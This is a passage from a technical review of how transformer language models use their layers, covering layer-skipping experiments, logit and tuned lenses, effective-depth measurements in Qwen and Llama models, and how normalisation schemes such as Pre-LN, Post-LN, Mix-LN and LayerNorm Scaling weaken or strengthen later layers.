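In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, skipping any layer has a somewhat larger effect on later predictions, but the contrast between the halves remains. The pattern also extends beyond text. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) applied the test to seven families of protein models, which work on amino acids instead of words. Some of these models learn by filling in hidden tokens anywhere in a sequence, so "later" tokens have no special role. For those models, they skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effects at hidden positions where they hadn't skipped it. In the largest ESM2 model, with 15 billion parameters, many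 layers in the second half could be skipped with little effect on the layers above. ESM3, which also learns from protein structure, was a partial exception, with its weakest effects in the early layers.

### How much follows from small updates

Small relative updates and weak causal effects are partly the same finding. After normalisation, only the stream's direction affects the next sublayer. If an update is at right angles to the stream and has 5% of its length, skipping it changes the next layer's normalised input by about 5%. If it has 50% of the stream's length, the change is about 46%. Late layers in Llama 3.1 70B make small updates, so skipping one necessarily changes the next layer's input only slightly.

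The next normalisation removes the part of an update that points along the stream, and late updates tend to point that way. A positive cosine between the update and the stream therefore further reduces the causal effect of an update of a given length, so the cosine isn't independent evidence either.

The size of a change in a layer's input doesn't alone determine how strongly the layer responds. The output step also normalises the stream, so removing a late layer changes the direction of the output step's input only slightly, yet the prediction can change considerably. Late layers seem to write in directions to which the output matrix is sensitive and later layers are not. Replacing a layer's update with a random vector of the same length and cosine with the stream would be one way to measure that difference. If later layers reacted just as weakly to the random vector, their low scores would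 reflect little more than the size of the update.

### Reaction and compensation

A high score is also ambiguous, because a later layer may compensate for the missing one by changing its own update. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in a 7-billion-parameter language model answering factual questions. They replaced the output of one attention sublayer with its output from other prompts. In one example, they did this at layer 18, and the attention sublayer of layer 20 then raised the score of the likeliest token more than before. Most other attention sublayers hardly changed. Several MLPs that normally lower that token's score lowered it less, which also reduced the effect of the replacement.

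Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary training text. It was usually incomplete, but on some prompts it exceeded the lost effect. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which can compensate even if no layer changes its output. Suppose the stream is the sum of two contributions at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. Dividing by that length gives the second contribution a length of 0.8. Without the first contribution, the total length is 4, and the second contribution has a length of 1 after division.

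High values of C(s,l) in the first half may therefore reflect compensation as well as normal use. The low values in the second half don't have this ambiguity, since they show little reaction of any kind. Experiments by McGrath and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared a layer's direct contribution to the most likely token's score with how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers react. The two measures agreed well only in the late layers, where few layers remain to react.

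### Pairs of layers that build on each other

The effect of skipping layer s passes from one later layer to the next. If layer 10 is skipped, layer 30's update may change because layer 30 uses layer 10's output, or because it uses the output of layer 20, which uses layer 10's. C(10, 30) is high in both cases.

To find direct links, Csordás and colleagues used a local version of the intervention. They take the normal run, remove layer s's update from the input of layer l alone, and see how layer l's update changes. All layers in between keep their original outputs:

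```
input to layer l = h(l) − u(s)
```

In the example, the link from layer 10 to layer 20 would still show up, and so would the one from 20 to 30, but the pair 10 and 30 would stand out only if layer 30 used layer 10's update itself. (The paper's formula subtracts h(s), the whole stream entering layer s. Its text describes removing only the layer's contribution, which is the version that matches the interpretation.)

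Llama 3.1 70B has few direct links between layers when the effect is measured only at later tokens, but they are strong, and some join layers that are far apart. Csordás and colleagues compare them to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later another "A". At the position of B, an attention head in a lower layer records that the previous token was A. At the second A, a head in a higher layer finds that record and copies B into the prediction. The second head can't do this without the first, so the example involves real composition across layers.

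In Qwen 3 32B, unlike in the Llama models, the early layers hardly build on what one another wrote at earlier tokens. The model starts to combine information from those tokens only around layer 40 of 64, and the local test shows that a single layer collects most of it. From that point on, the outputs of all the early layers matter. The late layers have little effect on later tokens, as in the Llama models, but their updates are relatively large, so relative size and causal effect lead to different conclusions about them.

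### Reading predictions with the logit lens

If late layers hardly feed other layers, their work should be visible in the prediction. Csordás and colleagues checked this by applying the logit lens at every layer:

```
LogitLens( h(l) ) = softmax( Norm( h(l) ) · W_out )
```

They compared the result with the final prediction in two ways. One was how many of the five likeliest tokens the two have in common. The other was the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the final prediction gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the lens gives them 50% each, the divergence is

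```
0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37
```

and it would be 0 if the two agreed exactly. In Llama 3.1 70B, the divergence begins to fall and the overlap begins to rise near the middle, close to where the cosine changes sign and the effect on later tokens fades. Lad and colleagues found much the same in models with 12 to 48 layers. The first half made little progress towards a prediction, and most of the convergence came in the second.

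The logit-lens cut-offs that Hu and colleagues found lie close to the top of Qwen2.5-32B because they mark where the prediction has mostly converged, rather than where it starts to converge. Their result and the one from Llama 3.1 70B are both compatible with a prediction that forms over the whole second half of the model.

The logit lens may also make this start look more sudden than it is. The output matrix was fitted to the last layer's output, and earlier layers may hold the same information in a different form. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia models with 160 million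 and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer, which translate the stream into the form that the last layer uses:

```
TunedLens( h(l) ) = LogitLens( A · h(l) + b )
```

In one GPT-Neo example, the logit lens gave no interpretable prediction before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. With the tuned lens, predictions usually improve smoothly from layer to layer. Siji and colleagues also saw divergence decline slowly when they used it on ESM2. Some of the sharp change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B may therefore be a change of format, as the stream moves closer to the format the output matrix can decode. That wouldn't explain the causal results, which use no lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a lens can show that a prediction is readable at some layer but not what role it plays in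 the computation.

### Whether refinement is waste

Csordás and colleagues think it looks wasteful for a model to use half its layers to refine a probability distribution. A model that answers questions needs only the top few probabilities to be right, and those layers could instead combine information into something new.

The independence of the late layers is a good argument for this view, since layers that need only the lower half's output could in principle run side by side. Lad and colleagues similarly found that swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting a layer, except at the first and last layers, so much of a layer's contribution survives in the wrong order. This held for middle layers in general, including some in the first half, where Csordás and colleagues saw strong dependence. The two findings are compatible because a swap mainly disrupts the link between two neighbours,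 and all the layers above still receive both outputs.

However, "refining the distribution" can include choosing the answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to track Pythia 6.9B's predictions across layers on multiple-choice questions. The valid options, such as the letters A to D, reached the top ranks within roughly the first half of the model, but the leading letter kept changing through the second half. When the model labelled reviews as positive or negative, "positive" ranked higher on average until the last layer.

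These results also show a weakness in counting the overlap of the top five tokens. If all four letters are already among the five most likely tokens, a late layer can turn a wrong answer into a right one without changing the overlap.

Gupta and colleagues tested part of their account without a lens. They copied the stream at the answer position from a review-labelling prompt into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at a later one. This shows that the model determines the kind of answer partway through its layers. However, the copied stream might already have contained the finished choice too, so the evidence that the model makes the choice itself late still comes from the lens.

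The training objective also favours using layers this way. At the many positions where several continuations are plausible, a more accurate distribution lowers the loss even if the most likely token stays the same. Whether the extra accuracy helps a user depends on the task, but Song and colleagues found that deleting a single deep layer can ruin a model's answers to maths problems.

There is therefore stronger evidence that the late layers' sequential order is wasted than that their parameters are. Removing one of these layers can change the answer, but stacking them seems to add little that a wider arrangement couldn't provide. Csordás and colleagues conclude that if late layers work independently, the residual stream must hold everything they need at the same time, so its number of dimensions may be an important bottleneck.

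## Whether larger models, reasoning models and harder questions use more layers

In Llama 3.1 70B, the late layers mostly refine the current prediction, at least on school-level maths problems. They could still matter more for harder questions, and larger models or models trained to reason might use them better. Hu and colleagues looked for all three effects in the Qwen 2.5 family and found little sign of any. Later experiments that controlled difficulty more tightly did find some of them.

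### Twelve versions of Qwen 2.5

Hu and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5, each in three versions. The base version was trained only to predict text, the instruct version was also trained to follow instructions, and the reasoning version was trained on long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a 2024 maths contest for high-school students. The table uses their three definitions of effective depth. Sign change is the layer where updates start to reinforce the residual stream. Half divergence is the layer where the logit lens's distance from the final prediction drops below half its maximum. Overlap is the layer where the lens's top five tokens first share more than 0.3 of their members with the final five.

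Each cell below gives the results for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, in that order. Layers are numbered from 0, so each effective depth ratio is the result plus one, divided by the number of layers.

| Size (layers) | Version | Sign change | Half divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (28) | Base | 16, 16, 16 | 20, 22, 23 | 23, 23, 23 |
| | Instruct | 16, 20, 19 | 21, 22, 23 | 23, 23, 23 |
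| | Reasoning | 17, 16, 17 | 20, 1, 24 | 23, 23, 24 |
| 7B (28) | Base | 16, 11, 16 | 23, 23, 23 | 24, 24, 24 |
| | Instruct | 17, 20, 18 | 25, 25, 25 | 26, 26, 26 |
| | Reasoning | 16, 16, 16 | 24, 24, 24 | 25, 25, 24 |
| 14B (48) | Base | 27, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| | Instruct | 27, 32, 30 | 40, 41, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| | Reasoning | 26, 30, 30 | 40, 39, 41 | 44, 44, 44 |
| 32B (64) | Base | 43, 46, 46 | 60, 57, 59 | 61, 59, 60 |
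| | Instruct | 43, 46, 43 | 60, 58, 58 | 61, 60, 60 |
| | Reasoning | 42, 42, 46 | 58, 55, 57 | 61, 58, 58 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more effective layers, but that the ratio of effective layers to total layers stays about the same. The instruct models are the best for comparing sizes, because the two smaller base models are specialised in maths. Measured by the sign change on GSM8K, the instruct ratios are about the same, at 0.75, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.73 from the smallest model to the largest.

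The logit-lens ratios rise slightly with model size, from 0.79 to 0.95 for half divergence on HellaSwag. Most of that rise occurs between the 1.5B and 7B models, which both have 28 layers, so extra depth can't be the cause. In the models that Muhtar and colleagues trained, the ratio measured by linear replacement fell as depth increased. Larger models therefore use a smaller, equal or larger share of their layers, depending on the test.

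The results are clearer for base and reasoning models, which differ by at most two layers in 33 of the 36 possible comparisons, with differences in both directions. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models do better because they reason over longer texts, not because they compute more deeply on each token. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) supports this by removing layers from Qwen and Llama models. The layers most critical for maths stayed the same after several kinds of further training. Neither result rules out that the same layers do something more useful after training, since both only show where in the model the computation happens.

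### One model, three answers

The three cut-offs for Qwen2.5-32B on HellaSwag (43, 60 and 61 of 64 layers) come from the same text, weights and updates. They differ because the sign change depends on the kind of update a layer makes, while the other two measures depend on how much of the current prediction the output matrix can already decode.

At layer 60, the overlap is still at most 0.3, which means that the lens and the final prediction share at most 1.5 of their five most likely tokens on average. Either the model computes most of its candidates in the last three layers, or it represents them earlier in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

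*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. In a test with one-word answers, the logit lens gave plausible answers from about two thirds of the way up in most models, but later in Qwen 2.5 than in any other family. The families have similar architectures, so Curth and colleagues attribute the difference to training. The high cut-offs of 60 and 61 may therefore reflect the format of Qwen's residual stream as much as the amount of computation left.

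The oddest number in the table is the 1 for the smallest reasoning model on GSM8K. Taken literally, it means that only two of the model's 28 layers are effective on school maths, compared with 21 on HellaSwag and 25 on competition maths. This is probably because the divergence was very high at layer 0. If it was more than twice as high there as at layer 1, the model met the criterion at layer 1, regardless of the later layers. The sign change gives 16 for the same model and questions, and the overlap gives 23. Hu and colleagues' warning about instability applies especially to the two logit-lens measures.

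### Flat results on harder questions

In the same table, the sign change does not come steadily later as questions get harder. In all four instruct models, it comes three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but no later on the much harder AIME24 than on GSM8K. The small difference between HellaSwag and GSM8K is probably due more to the change from ordinary prose to maths than to difficulty.

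Csordás and colleagues tested difficulty with a depth score, which is the average layer index weighted by each layer's importance:

```
d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l),   summed over all layers l
```

The importance e(l) measures how much skipping layer l changes later layers' updates at later tokens. A second version measures how much it changes the predictions at those tokens. The score rises if the processing of later tokens depends more on high layers.

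The experiment used 20 random examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of maths problems, and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions require chaining several facts. A two-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where a given author was born. The score stayed flat as the difficulty level and number of hops increased, in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in three Qwen 3 models.

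A depth score that averages layer indices can miss an increase in the number of layers used. If only layers 2 and 3 of a four-layer model matter for easy questions, and they matter equally, the score is 2.5. If all four layers matter equally for hard questions, the score is still 2.5, although the model uses twice as many layers. Harder problems may also need longer answers even if no single token is harder to compute.

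Csordás and colleagues also tested individual questions, rather than relying on averages. They replaced the residual stream of one token at one layer with that layer's average over many texts, and checked how much the answer changed. This shows the highest layer at which the model still needs information from that token. The last step of a multi-step sum depends on the results of the earlier steps, so the model should need the numbers for that step up to a higher layer. But in Llama 3.1 8B, all parts of the sum mattered about equally until the middle of the model and very little after that. The Qwen 3 models used information up to higher layers, but again to about the same layer for every step.

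Some apparent evidence that models use a fixed depth comes from how depth is measured. *When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) scored the "reasoning depth" of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each problem, and more than 90% of the scores fell within 0.01 of one another. But 40% of the score is the share of layers with above-median activation, which is always about half, and another 30% is the share of layers whose change in activation is in the top quarter, which is always about a quarter. Only the remaining 30% can vary much, so the score could hardly have detected a difference in depth between problems.

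### Where difficulty does make a difference

Curth and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had missed an effect because those tests defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. They gave models with up to 14 billion parameters short family stories such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." Each story ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so that the model had to give the answer as the next token. The stories required combining two to ten relations, with 100 stories for each number.

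In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed correct answers emerging at the same layer for all story lengths. In the largest models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers emerged several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

In a second experiment, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, which changed the model's answer. To track when information moved between tokens, they copied the original residual stream into the altered run at a single token and layer. If copying it at the changed word restores the original answer, the information needed for that answer has not yet moved to other tokens. In longer stories, it generally moved at lower layers. Models therefore seem to use more layers to combine information from long stories, partly because they start at lower layers. The depth score would not count this earlier start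 as deeper processing, and might even fall.

These effects are modest. In the simplest stories, which mentioned only brothers and sisters, the information also reached the final token earlier when the story was longer, but this did not hold for more varied stories. Late layers could also make predictions worse. Phi-4-Reasoning's top prediction was right for up to half of the ten-hop stories at intermediate layers, but for only 10% at the last layer. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because the prompt lacked the format the model was trained on.

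The depth a model uses also varies between tokens in the same answer. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, recorded the layer at which each token's logit-lens prediction first came close to the final one. In an example from the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B, words like "and" and "is" settled early, while results after an equals sign and final answers settled late. They then calculated the share of tokens in each answer that settled only in roughly the top 15% of layers. Across eight variants of reasoning models and four sets of hard questions, accuracy had an average correlation of 0.69 with this share and −0.59 with answer length.

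Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups and correlated the group averages, which makes the correlation look stronger than it is for individual answers. But the measure also helped choose between answers to the same question. On AIME 2025, a majority vote among 48 answers from GPT-OSS-120B was right 92.7% of the time. A majority vote among only the 24 answers with the highest share of late-settling tokens in their first 50 tokens was right 94.7% of the time.

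An average over tokens can hide such variation. If one token in twenty settles five layers later on hard questions, the mean over all tokens rises by only a quarter of a layer. The flat results of Hu and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues are therefore good evidence that whole answers don't shift to higher layers when questions get harder, but weaker evidence that no individual token does.

### Whether a deeper model is a stretched shallow one

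Csordás and colleagues next asked whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't. They took Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with 28 layers, and the separately trained 14B version, with 48, and ran the same text through both. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map A that predicts the large model's stream from the small model's. The error for layer m of the small model and layer l of the large one was

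```
error(m,l) = | h_14B(l) − A · h_1.5B(m) | / | h_14B(l) |
```

Csordás and colleagues used 1,344 maps to predict each of the larger model's 48 layers from each of the smaller model's 28. If the larger model used its 20 additional layers for new computations, about 20 of its layers should be unpredictable from the smaller model. Instead, the best matches were between layers at the same relative height. Layer 12 of 48, for instance, would match layer 7 of 28. They conclude that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one, which takes smaller steps towards the same result.

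The diagonal is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows which layer predicts best but not how accurate that prediction is. A best map with an error of 0.3 misses only 9% of the stream's squared length, but that 9% could contain a new intermediate result. Both models also begin with the same token and end with a prediction of the same next token. Any two models that move gradually from one to the other would probably show some diagonal, even if their intermediate computations differed. Csordás and colleagues tested only one pair of models because the maps took 80 GPU-days to train.

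Different models tend to have similar activations at similar relative depths. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models from five companies without fitting any maps between them. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and listed, for every text and layer, the ten other texts with the most similar residual streams. The lists were most alike for layers at similar relative depths, and this pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. The similarity may be superficial, however. In one example, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of ten neighbours, many of which ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

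The stretching wasn't uniform either. The early layers of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B matched those of the 32-layer Mistral 7B almost one to one, while many of its middle layers corresponded to only a few of Mistral's. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs a similar number of layers to parse its input, whereas the middle layers may do more abstract, optional work that small models compress. If so, a deeper model gains most of its extra capacity in the middle. This only partly fits Csordás and colleagues' reading, because the extra middle layers could perform new steps as well as smaller ones.

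### Why deeper models still do better

Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones scored higher, even after a regression controlled for the width of the residual stream and of the MLPs (p < 0.0001). The regression didn't control for the amount or quality of training data, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It is also not obvious why additional layers should help if they only spread out the same computation.

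One way to reconcile the two findings is that similar layers average out each other's errors. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared three accounts of what depth does:

- Each layer builds a more abstract result from the one below.
- The layers take small steps along one smooth path, so a deeper model follows the path more exactly.
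- Many layers make noisy attempts at the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer turns the residual stream. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle, while most middle layers turned it by similar small angles. Only 0.4% of tokens largely stopped changing in the middle layers, and the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the average turn per middle layer shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This is evidence against the first account for most layers. Neighbouring updates also pointed in mostly unrelated directions, which is evidence against a smooth path.

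The accounts also predict different relations between depth and loss. If each of L layers supplies 1/L of the transformation with an independent error of about that size, the errors add up like a random walk:

```
error of one layer   ∝ 1/L
error of the sum     ∝ √L · 1/L = 1/√L
extra loss           ∝ (error of the sum)² = 1/L
```

The last step holds because the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum. Averaging therefore predicts that doubling the number of layers, L, halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. For a smooth path, the error of one layer shrinks as 1/L², so by the same steps the extra loss is proportional to 1/L³ once training has converged. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from Chinchilla, a series of models that DeepMind trained at different sizes, and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which is close to the 1 predicted for averaging and far from the 3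 predicted for a smooth path.

The fit assumes that depth, width and data contribute separately to the loss, and Liu and colleagues accept that another mechanism could produce the same exponent. Pure averaging is also hard to reconcile with the strong dependence between early layers in Llama 3.1 70B. Liu and colleagues consider a mixed case more plausible, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging happens within each group. A 50-layer model might use ten layers for each of five jobs, and a 100-layer model might use twenty layers for each of the same five. Such models would produce the diagonal pattern, and the deeper one would still predict better. Its extra layers would contribute to the current prediction without adding a new kind of step.

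### Architecture or training objective

Csordás and colleagues then tried to find out why models use a fixed depth. One possible cause is the architecture. Each layer in a standard transformer has its own weights, so a skill learned in layer 5 isn't available in layer 20 unless layer 20 learns it too. For example, a calculation with two multiplications in sequence requires layers at two different depths to have learned multiplication. The other possible cause is the training objective. Language models have to predict everything in a text, including questions that nobody could guess, and modelling that uncertainty may take up layers that could otherwise help compute the answer.

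To separate the two, they trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems. Some were standard transformers and others were MoEUTs, which apply the same group of layers repeatedly and choose among many small sub-networks at each step. Half the models learned to predict both the question and the answer, and the other half only the answer.

Standard transformers used more of their layers when they learned to predict only the answer, not the question as well. MoEUT used more layers than the standard transformer even when it learned both, and the increase was clearer when it learned only the answer. All the models trained from scratch used more depth for later steps of a calculation, most visibly the MoEUTs. Using more layers did not always improve results. On problems longer than those in training, the standard transformer scored 41% when it learned both and 48% when it learned only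 the answer. MoEUT scored 36% and 63%, so when it learned both, it did worse than the standard transformer despite using more layers.

These results suggest that architecture and objective both matter, but the evidence is thin. The models had 244 million parameters, and Csordás and colleagues judged depth by inspecting four example problems. Models that "think" by passing the residual stream through the same layers several times may solve the problem if the architecture is the main cause, but probably won't if the objective is.

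Changing the objective after pre-training had much less effect. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic, and its late layers at first seemed to matter more, but in individual examples the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Training on answers alone made no difference.

Curth and colleagues did see a clear change when they fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on family stories. Longer stories then needed more layers, especially in the larger models. The learning rate was ten times that of the Llama experiment, and the models lost their general language ability entirely. They also did worse on stories longer than those in training, perhaps because they had no spare layers. When Curth and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer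 stories, but correct answers emerged at about the same layer regardless of story length. This is consistent with the idea that predicting ordinary text occupies layers the task could otherwise use, though the two kinds of fine-tuning also differ in how much of the model they can change.

### Ratios below five percent

Gahtan and colleagues used autocorrelation to compare the state of the residual stream at different layers, and their measure gives much lower ratios than any of these tests. They applied it to sixteen models, and every model with at least 7 billion parameters had an effective depth ratio below 0.05.

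That is no sign of waste, because the score stays below 2 even if all updates are unrelated. The ratio would then be 2/(L + 1), or 6.1% for 32 layers and 3.1% for 64, so doubling the number of layers nearly halves it even when none of the new layers repeats anything. Models with random weights, which have learned nothing, also score about the same as trained ones:

| Model | Layers | Ratio when trained | Ratio with random weights |
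|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.021 | 0.022 |

Most of the ratio therefore comes from how residual connections add up updates. Training may affect how far the ratio is from the value it would have if updates were unrelated. In fifteen of the sixteen models, the ratio was 20% to 44% below that value, and Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to similarity between the updates of different layers.

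This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that neighbouring updates point in unrelated directions, because the two groups measured different things. Gahtan and colleagues compared which texts a layer treats as alike, regardless of direction. Suppose one layer separates sports articles from political ones along one direction, and the next layer does the same along another. The angle between their updates could be 90 degrees, yet the autocorrelation measure would rate them as near copies. Later layers might need only one of the two updates, or they might read both and average out the noise.

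The ratio is also a poor indicator of how capable a model is. Among five Qwen3.5 models, those with lower ratios tended to have higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.90), probably because the larger models in the family tend to have more layers. The measure did not work well for choosing which layers to delete, and Block Influence did better.

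## How normalisation weakens later layers, and attempts to correct it

The usual explanation for weak later layers is that Pre-LN lets the residual stream keep growing, so an update of the same length changes its direction less and less. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) formalises this explanation and proposes a one-line correction called LayerNorm Scaling. The correction lowered the loss in most experiments, but a later group found that it had shifted the model's computation towards the early layers.

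### How the stream dilutes updates

The growth of the stream is usually expressed as its variance σ², which is roughly the average squared entry of the vector. That makes σ proportional to the vector's length. Suppose that the stream starts with a variance of 1 and that every layer adds an independent update, also with a variance of 1. Counting layers from 1, the stream entering layer l has variance l, and

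```
relative size of update l = 1 / √l
```

The size of a layer's update relative to the residual stream is 0.25 at layer 16 and 0.125 at layer 64. Although both layers write updates of the same size, the update at layer 16 turns the stream by about 14 degrees and the one at layer 64 by about 7.

The growth also affects how later layers react to earlier ones. The derivative of a sublayer describes how a small change in the stream entering it changes the stream leaving it. For a sublayer F in a Pre-LN model, it is approximately

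```
derivative = I + F′ / σ
```

The identity matrix I stands for the residual connection, which passes the change on unaltered. F′ is the sublayer's response to its normalised input, and the division by σ comes from the normalisation. As σ grows, the second term shrinks and the derivative approaches the identity.

A layer with such a derivative still uses its input, but each earlier update makes up a smaller share of the residual stream as the stream's norm grows. This fits the weak causal effects that Csordás and colleagues found in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B.

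Sun and colleagues averaged the derivative over tokens in Llama 2 7B and found that it was closer to the identity in deeper layers. Averaging may exaggerate this trend, because effects with opposite signs at different tokens cancel out.

### What the theorem requires

For their theorem, Sun and colleagues treated the stream and the weights as independent normal random variables. They first derived that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. They then derived an upper limit for the derivative of the final stream with respect to the first:

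```
size of derivative ≤ product over all layers of ( 1 + A/σ(l) + B/σ(l)² )
```

A and B depend on the model's dimensions and the size of its weights, and are the same at every layer. If the variance grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that their product stays below a fixed number, however many layers there are. The paper concludes that very deep layers are almost identity maps. With A = 1 and B = 0, for example, the factor at layer 20 is 1.00005 if σ² = e^l, but 1.22 if σ² = l.

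The conclusion therefore depends on exponential growth, which is hard to reconcile with constant A and B. Normalised inputs and weights of a fixed size produce updates of limited length. If no update is longer than c, L updates add at most cL to the stream's length, so the variance grows no faster than the square of the depth. Exponential growth would require ever larger weights in later layers, and their updates would then grow as fast as the stream instead of shrinking relative to it.

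The linear case also has a problem. The paper gives a limit proportional to L, but substituting σ = √l into the formula gives roughly e^(2A√L), which rises much faster and hardly constrains the layers. The simple argument about dilution still holds despite these objections, but it predicts a gradual decline with depth rather than a collapse.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that the variance rose exponentially across the layers of a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, reaching about 175 in the last layer. *SiameseNorm* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports near-exponential growth of the stream's length in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Normalised inputs alone can't cause this, so the later layers must have learned to write larger updates. Li, Han and colleagues think this makes training harder, because a layer has to learn extreme output sizes just to keep its relative influence.

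*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) found another sign of such compensation. After normalising a sublayer's input, a model multiplies each entry by a learned weight. In most of the 16 language models it examined, the weights applied before the MLPs changed systematically with depth, and in Llama 2 7B they grew almost steadily. Later MLPs in that model therefore receive larger inputs, which helps them make larger updates. How much the updates shrink relative to the stream depends on whether such compensation keeps up with the stream's growth, which may be why the late layers of Qwen 3 32B still make relatively large updates.

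### Post-LN shows the opposite pattern

In Post-LN, the design of the original transformer, normalisation applies to the stream itself:

```
h_new = Norm( h + F(h) )
derivative = ( I + F′ ) / σ
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the sum h + F(h), and normalisation divides both the residual stream and the update by σ. If the stream and the update are independent and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 2, so normalisation divides it by √2. At any depth, each new update is as large as the whole stream before it, and normalisation shrinks everything written earlier by 29%. After 24 sublayers, or 12 layers, the original content carried by the residual connections has shrunk to 1/4096 of its size.

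The training signal shrinks by the same factor as it travels back along the direct path. Paths through the sublayers can make up for some of this loss, but early layers still tend to receive a weak signal. Post-LN should therefore have strong late layers and weak early ones.

Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, tested how normalisation affects later layers by deleting one layer at a time. In Llama 2 7B, which uses Pre-LN, deleting a deep layer hardly changed the MMLU score, while deleting an early one lowered it substantially. In BERT-large, an older Post-LN model, late layers mattered more than early ones for answering questions about a passage, and deleting layer 2 or 3 slightly improved the score. Sun and colleagues also found the Pre-LN pattern in Qwen3, DeepSeek-7B and Llama 2 13B.

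BERT differs from the others in much more than normalisation. For instance, it was trained to fill in hidden words rather than to predict the next one. Li and colleagues therefore trained two 12-layer models with 130 million parameters on the same 2.2 billion tokens, changing only the normalisation. They then fine-tuned both and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In the Post-LN model, deleting any of the first eight layers did little harm, while the last three layers were critical. In the Pre-LN model, most layers after the first were expendable.

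This is good evidence that the placement of normalisation affects which layers matter. But the Post-LN model was no better for having its important layers at the top, since the two models had almost the same perplexity (26.95 with Post-LN and 26.78 with Pre-LN). ARC-Easy also can't show much damage in models this small, because a Pre-LN model with 250 million parameters scored only 40% after fine-tuning, compared with 25% for models whose training had failed.

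Both groups call Pre-LN the root cause of weak deep layers, but one of Sun and colleagues' results suggests it isn't the whole explanation. In Qwen 2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, deeper layers mattered much less than early ones in the language part, but all layers mattered about equally in the vision part.

Li, Yin and Liu's Mix-LN uses Post-LN for the first quarter of the layers and Pre-LN for the rest. Because the Post-LN section is short, the gradient shrinks less on its way back to the earliest layers than it would with Post-LN throughout. Compared with Pre-LN, Mix-LN lowered perplexity from 34.77 to 33.12 in a model with 71 million parameters and from 18.65 to 18.18 in one with a billion. In the 130-million-parameter model, deleting deep layers also reduced performance more than it did with Pre-LN.

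The method has some of Post-LN's instability. At 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues had to reduce the share of layers using Post-LN to 6.25%, or two of 32. When Sun and colleagues trained the billion-parameter version for longer, it failed with a perplexity above 1,400.

### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun, Song and colleagues wanted to limit the growth of the stream without giving up Pre-LN. LayerNorm Scaling multiplies the normalised input of both sublayers in layer l by 1/√l, counting from 1:

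```
input to sublayer = Norm( h ) · 1/√l
```

The factor is 1 in the first layer, 0.25 in layer 16 and 0.125 in layer 64. It needs no tuning and adds no parameters. Sun and colleagues obtained the following perplexities:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-LN | LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 2.2B | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250M | 3.9B | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350M | 6.0B | 19.58 | 18.20 |
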